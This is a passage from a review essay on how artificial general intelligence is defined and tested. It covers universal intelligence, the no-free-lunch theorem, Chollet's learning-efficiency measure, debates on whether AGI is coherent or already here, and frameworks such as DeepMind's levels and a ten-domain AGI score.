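They call the rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify the most natural machines from how easily they imitate one another, but his equations had no solution. We could accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard. In one direction, the rigged machine needs just 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one if AIXI abandons the rule only when it expects a reward below 0.001.

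If agent 1 had done better in both environments, no choice of weights could have changed the ranking in the table. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has such an advantage over another across all computable environments, because for any agent there is some environment that gives high reward for its actions and low reward for the alternative. One system can be better at every task on a limited list, but current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the ranking can still depend on the weights.

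### The no-free-lunch theorem

It may seem fairer to give every problem the same weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no method of searching for solutions is then better than any other. They assume a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm tries one candidate at a time, can use the scores so far to choose the next, and never tries the same one twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m and any sequence d of m scores,

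Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

P(d | f, m, a₁) is the probability that algorithm a₁ obtains exactly the scores d in its first m steps on problem f. For every sequence of scores, this probability summed over all problems is the same for every algorithm, so all algorithms, including random search, have the same average performance.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens two boxes, and may choose the second after looking in the first. Every strategy finds at least one prize in exactly six of the eight arrangements. The opened boxes provide no information about the third, because for each arrangement in which it contains a prize, there is an otherwise identical one in which it is empty.

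Now suppose there are always exactly two prizes, in neighbouring boxes, so only two arrangements remain. Opening the middle box first always finds a prize, while opening the left box first finds one only half the time. The middle-box strategy is better because it fits the structure of these problems. Wolpert and Macready conclude more generally that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it faces.

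The theorem rules out an algorithm that is better on average over all possible problems, but nearly all of those problems have no pattern to find. For example, there are 2^1000 possible tables of 1,000 yes-or-no answers but fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one table in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The others are practically random. An algorithm that does well on the structured problems must do slightly worse than chance, on average, on the rest, but this doesn't matter if we never meet them.

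Legg and Hutter reply to the theorem on these grounds, since their formula does not weight environments equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) supports them by proving that, for classification problems, some algorithms do better on average than others if simpler problems have more weight. The ideal algorithms in that proof cannot be run exactly, so *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is more relevant to practical systems. It argues that the problems we care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks already have built-in biases that suit it.

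We can't prove that this structure will last. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that ignoring it would make general intelligence futile, "which contradicts our experience". But the treatise acknowledges that this justification is circular, because relying on past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. This problem, which goes back to David Hume, affects human learning just as much, so it gives no reason to expect machines to fail where people succeed.

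### Chollet's efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet agrees that the tasks of our universe are a special selection, but he thinks human intelligence is more specialised still. He compares it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so a statistician could find a general factor of fitness, yet no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. Yann LeCun also uses human specialisation to argue against the idea of general intelligence, but Chollet concludes only that it is unsound to aim for AGI "in an absolute sense". He considers it legitimate to aim for a system that covers the same range of tasks as people.

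Chollet also distinguishes intelligence from skill. Developers can give a system almost any skill by programming in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and neither shows that it could learn something else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task within the chosen range contributes

skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

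Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it gets while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar games, and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the denominators (priors plus experience) are 20 and 1,000, so the first system is 50 times as intelligent on this measure.

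Legg and Hutter object to putting efficiency in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But this example is about computing resources, and their own measure already favours agents that learn quickly from data. Their real disagreement with Chollet is over prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of correct responses could have a very high Υ, whereas Chollet would count the table as priors and give it a tiny score.

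Ordinary ideas about intelligence support Chollet's view. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that nobody thinks a competent adult is unintelligent for not knowing a subject they have never come across. A benchmark score, by contrast, reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. Because outsiders do not know the training data, they cannot separate the two or calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula. To avoid this problem, he proposes tests that require only knowledge people have from birth or soon after, about objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. The ARC-AGI benchmarks came out of this proposal. The complete formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Υ, it depends on a reference machine.

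*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency. The difference matters for forecasts. An AI that needed thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading to learn medicine, but then treated patients better than doctors do, would be a poor learner by Chollet's standard. If it also outperformed people in most other occupations, it would still meet OpenAI's charter definition.

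### Bennett's artificial scientist

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) criticises both formulas for measuring software in isolation. Bennett writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Changing the hardware or the environment can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same, so a claim about the software alone is incomplete. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with two set-ups.

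Bennett's objection applies to simplicity as well. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that without an interpreter, such as a programming language, all behaviours would be equally complex. Bennett would therefore replace Occam's razor with a preference for the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule generalised 110–500% better than choosing the simplest hypothesis. The result is encouraging, but binary arithmetic is much narrower than the range of problems AGI would face.

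Bennett defines intelligence as the adaptability of the whole system, including how much data and energy it needs. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has.

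This standard captures the ability to deal with unforeseen problems, which are what research consists of, and the comparison needs no weights. But it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If an AI can prove theorems that no scientist can but fails at one task that a scientist manages, neither is more adaptable than the other. On a strict reading, that single failure would keep the AI from counting as AGI. The standard is also demanding, since most adults are not scientists, and Bennett does not specify which scientist to compare the AI with.

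### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no definition can avoid choices like these. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent and a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent has to satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and the ability to judge its own chances of success. The breadth condition, for example, might require the agent to succeed on at least 95% of tasks drawn from the distribution.

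His first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. He proves it by comparing a distribution that contains only a task the agent can do with one that contains only a task it can't. The theorem is correct, and it applies to real systems because anyone who claims to have built AGI has implicitly chosen some tasks. But this dependence on tasks doesn't make the concept incoherent. Whether someone is a good driver also depends on the roads, and examiners deal with this by specifying a route.

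Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can cost an agent its AGI status. His proof does not show this, because it moves more probability onto a failing task than the failure rate the breadth condition tolerates. Suppose the condition tolerates 5% failures and the agent fails on 1% of tasks. If no group of tasks becomes more than 4 percentage points more likely, the failure rate cannot exceed 5%, so the agent still passes. Only an agent right at the limit is as fragile as Majumdar claims. Real changes can easily be larger than 4 points, as when a company moves a system from benchmarks to customers' work, so developers need a safety margin.

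His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. It states that a robustness guarantee fails if some disturbance, such as rewording the instructions, lowers performance on any share of tasks, however small. This is true only if the guarantee allows no exceptions. If it allows exceptions on 5% of tasks and the rewording lowers performance on 1%, the guarantee holds. The theorem on transfer is sound but weaker than his summary of it. It limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on its practice tasks and on new ones, not how well the agent can do on the new ones.

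The most ambitious claim is that no computer program can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can examine the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, because an examiner may be unable to tell what they will eventually do. But Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget, so they must stop. If the tasks also end, an evaluator can run an agent on a finite set of them and count the failures. Even with infinitely many tasks, running the agent on enough of them to cover 99.9% of the probability would give the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

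In practice, evaluators would use a random sample. If an agent failed on 10 of 1,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, well below a limit of 5%. For the same reason, Majumdar's conclusion that AI systems cannot certify their own successors is not much of an obstacle to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Developers and their systems need good evidence that a new version is better, not a procedure that works for every conceivable program. Majumdar is right, however, that no finite sample can show that an agent stays below the limit for every possible distribution of tasks. A kind of task missing from the sample may become common later, and evaluators in 2026 cannot draw a random sample of the work people will want done in 2030.

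Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" because they treat AGI as a single event that does not depend on any choice of tasks. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that give a date but don't specify tasks. It does not apply to a forecast that by the end of 2029 an AI system will complete 95% of jobs drawn at random from a particular freelance marketplace, to the clients' satisfaction and for no more than a person would charge. That forecast could turn out to be wrong, but it has a definite meaning because it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of performance and the budget.

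## The case that AGI is not a coherent target, and the replies

Some critics think that a forecast with a precise list of tasks is no longer about AGI, because AGI itself is incoherent. They can mean four things by this. The concept may be contradictory, so that nothing could satisfy it. It may be vague, with no clear line between systems that qualify and systems that don't. It may be relative, so that whether a system qualifies depends on the choice of tasks. Or its technical language may obscure values and commercial interests. The first objection would rule out AGI by any date. The other three are less serious for a forecast, because a more careful definition can at least partly answer them.

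### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, where playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves. Human memory is too small for this, so even the best players are far worse than computers.

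Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both as approximate versions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He was also more impressed by chess than LeCun was, because people invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

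LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. A rough count supports the first part. Sixty yes-or-no inputs have 2^60, or about 10^18, possible combinations. A function can assign either yes or no to each combination, so there are about 2^(10^18) functions. If a brain has 10^14 connections and 32 bits describe each one, it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible states. The exponent for the functions is more than 300 times larger, so a brain can represent almost none of them. The gap is even larger for real inputs such as a small photograph, which contains far more than 60 bits.

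But the same count applies to a computer with 400 terabytes of storage, which also holds 3.2 × 10^15 bits. We still call it general-purpose because we can program it for the tasks we have. Nearly all the functions it can't represent are patternless tables of answers that nobody would want.

Hassabis's argument has a different weakness, which is that a cheap laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and so is a patient person with a pencil, plenty of paper and a list of instructions. Both can carry out a procedure, but discovering one is much harder. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that a universal machine usually runs another machine's procedure much more slowly than the original does, and could be much less intelligent for that reason. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply to Hassabis that even if brains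 are approximately Turing machines, real people have limited memory, time and attention.

Most definitions of AGI fall between these positions. They compare a system with people on what it can do or learn, with realistic resources, on tasks that people care about. LeCun complains that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, but human-level intelligence is a standard of this kind, so if the word "general" is the problem, a forecaster can write "human-level" instead.

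Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that the wording of a field's goal matters, because researchers who believe that people are general will aim to imitate people, which they consider too limited an ambition. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but a misleading name does not make the goal contradictory.

Melanie Mitchell suspects that the idea of AGI rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. In an essay for *Science*, Mitchell (2024) writes that AI researchers often treat intelligence as one agent's ability to optimise for a goal, but that most cognitive scientists would deny that it is a quantity on a single scale that can be turned up at will. They see intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to an evolutionary niche. Many also doubt that engineers can separate its "cognitive" part from the body, the emotions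 and other people, and capture it in a machine. In spring 2026 Mitchell helped convene a working group on whether AI companies' definitions of AGI are coherent. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants disagreed on some points, but agreed that people who study natural intelligence don't necessarily focus on the conception of intelligence common in discussions of AGI.

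If Mitchell is right, a system that passes many isolated tests may still fail at work that depends on dealing with people. That would count against some forecasts, but it would not make the target contradictory, because a definition based on completed work doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity or that it can exist without a body. Whether a machine can run a hospital department is a factual question under any theory of intelligence. The charge of contradiction therefore holds only against definitions that require success at every possible task.

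### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

They arrive at this definition by classifying the existing ones. Some require an AI to do tasks straight away, while others require only that it can learn them. The tasks can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. They then test whether definitions are feasible, internally consistent and assessable. In their view, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence isn't feasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. The "well-educated adult" standard is inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general. OpenAI's charter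 definition isn't assessable, because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, SAI, has trouble meeting the same tests. It requires a system to be able to learn to outperform people at every human task, while the charter requires a system to outperform them only at most valuable work. Taken literally, SAI may be impossible, because many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can learn to play it better. SAI does have the advantage that a system needn't have every skill at once. But the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against truly general AI, also limits adaptation, because it applies to methods for finding solutions. SAI avoids the theorem only by leaving out useless tasks, and ordinary definitions of AGI can do the same.

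Dropping the word "general" removes the inconsistency they object to, but "any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the definitions they reject. It also keeps human performance as the standard, although they criticise benchmarks that rely on it.

SAI is the hardest to assess. Suppose one system learns tax law in 10 hours and protein chemistry in 1,000, while another does the reverse. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each subject matters and whether "speed" refers to hours, examples or computing costs. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", but they leave that term undefined and call the choice largely separate from their argument. An evaluator can't treat it as separate, because any test of SAI requires someone to decide which tasks to include, the same problem they find in the charter. They also don't specify how fast is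 fast enough, so nobody could give a date for SAI's arrival.

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity when it learns them together, and AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein structures by concentrating on that problem. But the paper accepts that a broad system could match a specialist by sending each problem to a specialised part of itself. A broad system could also run AlphaFold, as a biologist does. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that today's language models already use other computational modules for tasks they do poorly. The benefits of specialisation therefore don't rule out a single system that covers many tasks.

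This leaves the proposal's emphasis on learning speed. The paper describes the proposal as closest to Chollet's definition, which already measured intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

### Clear from afar and vague up close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is a clear destination until you get close. A driver leaving New York only needs to know that it is in northern California, but near the end of the journey, it starts to matter whether an outlying town counts as part of the Bay Area.

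Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the same point in a 2026 essay. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that current systems are now inside it, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

A concept can be vague and still be coherent. No exact height separates a hill from a mountain, but Everest is certainly a mountain. Mitchell recounts how the boundary of AGI has also shifted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Researchers later learned that it is much easier to build a chess champion than a robot that can fix the plumbing. Definitions then narrowed to "cognitive tasks", or to "most" valuable work, which leaves out much of what robots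 can't do, so a system could now count as AGI without being able to grease a car.

A vague term is a problem for a forecast if its definitions would be met at dates further apart than those the forecast has to distinguish. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. A ten-year spread would hardly affect a prediction about the coming century, but the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 is only four years, so the choice of definition can easily decide whether a forecast for that period comes true. Toner attributes the spread to AI being much better at some tasks than others. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time.

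Even people who use the same definition can disagree about whether a model meets it. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejected the claim. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the job-replacement definition to require that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He thinks the models available when he wrote, which included Claude Opus 4.6, clearly did not meet that standard.

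Toner recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why it matters. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of milestones. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as being that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society. If so, we could learn little from an AGI date about when the economy will change, but we could still learn when a system will have a particular capability, provided the forecaster names it.

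### The argument that AGI is already here

If AGI has clear cases despite its vague boundary, current models might already be among them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought so in 2023. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that makes much broader abilities possible, so generality arrived with language models. This argument holds if AGI means breadth alone, but it leaves open when AI will match people's skill.

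A February 2026 comment in *Nature* sets a higher standard. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, colleagues who work across AI, linguistics and philosophy. They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within those areas. According to an article by Erika Johnson for their university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superintelligence, because such requirements would disqualify people too.

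They then consider three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models. Johnson also mentions a 2025 Turing test in which participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans.

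Several critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, a table for conversations of 1,000 characters would need about 10^1477 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right that they differ, but nobody could build the table. A real system that holds good conversations must therefore use a more compact method, and the example doesn't show that such a system lacks intelligence.

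Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rely on experiments instead. Researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with new photographs too, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models often reached the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a better objection than the imaginary table, because a different process can produce different results when conditions change. It is weaker against a definition based only on performance, since evaluators could test the models under those conditions too.

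*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Vannacci says we know how the models work because engineers built them to predict text statistically, so we can explain their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for what a system does. It is hard to see how any machine could pass this test once its builders understood it. By the same logic, a complete explanation of the brain would cast doubt on whether people are intelligent. Bergen, one of the comment's authors, also denies that we have such an explanation for language models, and told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

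*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. People who reject functionalism can reject the conclusion about intelligence and still accept a forecast about which jobs a machine will be able to do.

Other critics object to how the comment uses its terms. *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that it slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story points to a related shift on Daily Nous. The comment starts from a human-centred definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but it answers the objection that language models have no body by dismissing the demand for motor control as a human-centred bias.

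Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and they accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining it in their comment. That meaning fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition better than Gubrud's earlier one, which was about replacing people in particular kinds of work, so there was no single original meaning for Chen and his colleagues to abandon.

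A more serious problem is the gap between the *Nature* comment's starting definition and its evidence. As with a bar exam, success at an olympiad is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A model might win a medal but still fail at tasks that most office workers find easy. The comment makes a good case that AI has met one reasonable standard for general intelligence, but it does not show that AI can do almost all human cognitive tasks.

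Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. His judgment shows how far expectations have moved, since someone who wants AGI to match an ordinary adult could take the first part as praise.

### One system and several verdicts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines how much the definition of AGI affects the verdict on the claim that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, and uses evidence about systems from 2024 and 2025.

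| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if the set is broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Position on a scale of breadth and skill | "Emerging" AGI, below the "competent" level |
| A well-educated adult's full range of abilities | Fails, partly because of poor long-term memory |
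| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails, because the best 2025 competition entry solved only 24% of a set of new puzzles |

The first and fourth rows can both use a well-educated adult as the standard. A system that is better than this adult at nine abilities but can't store new memories outperforms the adult on many tasks without matching the adult's full range. Two people could therefore agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

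The charge of relativity is correct but, like Majumdar's criticism of AGI timelines, it applies only to forecasts that don't specify a definition. Aguilera Briones adds that the best definition depends on its purpose. He wants one that independent evaluators can apply, because regulations and contracts may depend on their verdict. A forecaster needs a definition tied to measurable trends, while a regulator who wants early warning of danger may prefer one that is met too soon. Because these needs conflict, a definition that works well in a contract may work poorly in a forecast.

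### Values in the definition

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people argue about endlessly even when nobody is confused. Calling something a work of art is partly praise, so people can agree on the facts about it and still disagree about whether it is art. Aguilera Briones argues that general intelligence has several of the same features. The concept expresses approval, has many parts, stays open to revision as new cases appear, and has rival users who know that others dispute it. He leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition, a shared example that all sides accept, looks doubtful here, because Chen and his colleagues treat human beings as the model case of general intelligence, while LeCun denies that humans have it.

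Aguilera Briones predicts from this partial fit that evidence about AI's capabilities will not settle the argument by itself. That seems right while systems meet only some of the definitions, but the dispute should narrow as they meet more. Parts of his table are already out of date. The puzzles in its last row came from ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since done far better on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. If one system met every definition in the table, the remaining disagreement would matter much less in practice.

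The values built into definitions of AGI are easiest to see in the economic ones. Replacing paid accountants would count towards meeting OpenAI's charter definition, but helping people care for relatives without pay would not. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that many definitions present choices like this as purely technical.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, conclude that the field should give up AGI as its main goal. They think this goal makes six problems worse. Researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't. Poorly defined concepts weaken experiments. Value judgments pass for technical facts. Luck and financial incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. The people whom AI will affect and experts from other fields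 have little say.

One reply is to keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, and they credit Google DeepMind researchers with a definition that avoids some of the problems. They still prefer to drop AGI, because its appeal is that it gives the field a single unifying goal, and they want many specific ones. They also think the words "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. For researchers who insist on an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

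This argument is about how to run a research field, and it could be right even if AGI were perfectly well defined. Its evidence consists mostly of examples, which show that AI research has the six problems but not how much smaller they would be without AGI as a goal. Companies would still compete for benchmark scores and computing power under another slogan. "Benefiting human beings" is also at least as contested as AGI, although nobody is likely to mistake it for a technical measurement. The charge of hidden values still justifies asking people who define AGI to explain why they chose the tasks in their definitions.

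### Whose interests the term serves

Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political objection in *The Myth of AGI*. They call AGI a vague term for a technology that is somehow supposed to bring endless abundance, and argue that it helps technology executives attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. They say the promise of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure that President Trump announced in January 2025, and a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They also argue that this promise makes present problems seem less urgent, and cite Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

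The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who warn of an AI catastrophe help sustain the same idea, because they too describe AI as supremely capable.

Like Huang's interest in selling chips, these motives are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the term is meaningless. The incentives also don't all favour the same claim. Aguilera Briones observes that a company can gain from telling investors that AGI is arriving and telling regulators that it is still far off. Critics have interests too. *Learning Abstractions*, by LeCun and Manyika, lists LeCun as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and the paper he co-wrote against AGI favours self-supervised learning and world models, which he has long promoted, over the language models that dominate the industry.

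The charge matters in practice because outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's verdict when the company writes its own definition of AGI, decides whether its product meets it, and profits from the answer. Aguilera Briones would therefore record who wrote a definition, who benefits from the result, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. A forecast of AGI by 2030 needs the same safeguards, especially a definition that the forecaster can't revise once the results are known.

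## Tests that claim to show whether a system is AGI

Publishing a test in advance keeps the definition of AGI fixed while the results come in. To show whether a system is AGI, the test needs a set of tasks, a rule for combining the scores and a threshold. Several of the best-known proposals lack at least one of these.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, proposes rating breadth and performance separately. It classifies a system as narrow or general, then gives it one of five performance levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system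 outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people who can do the task at all, so a system that translates from Korean is compared only with people who know Korean.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. They thought Competent AGI best matched many earlier definitions, including Legg's, and placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

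Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, except that it will be very high but probably below 100%. A system could therefore be Competent without being a "minimal AGI", Legg's later term for AI that can do at least the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. Suppose there are 100 cognitive tasks and a typical person can do 60 of them. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 97 is probably Competent, but it is not a minimal AGI if the three it fails are among those 60. A system that can do only those 60 is a minimal AGI but probably not a Competent one.

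In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose replacing the two-way split between narrow and general AI with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

In March 2026 another DeepMind team, again including Legg and Morris, defined the abilities more specifically. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

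Evaluators would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues keep the ten percentages separate. They think a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They also think a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

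If lagging behind means scoring below the median, most people would fail too. If ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would score above the median in all of them. Human abilities do correlate, which raises the share, but only to one in 11 if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. A system could therefore match a typical person overall and still fail this standard.

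The framework has not yet shown whether any real system is AGI, because its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind has offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests, according to Huxiu.

### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the "well-educated adult" standard into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its ten domains come from the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and each is worth 10 points. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

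| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

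Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let assessors judge by hand whether a system can do them. This makes the score harder to game than one based on a fixed set of questions, but two assessors may disagree. The score does not cover physical skills or specialised job skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a predictor of automation.

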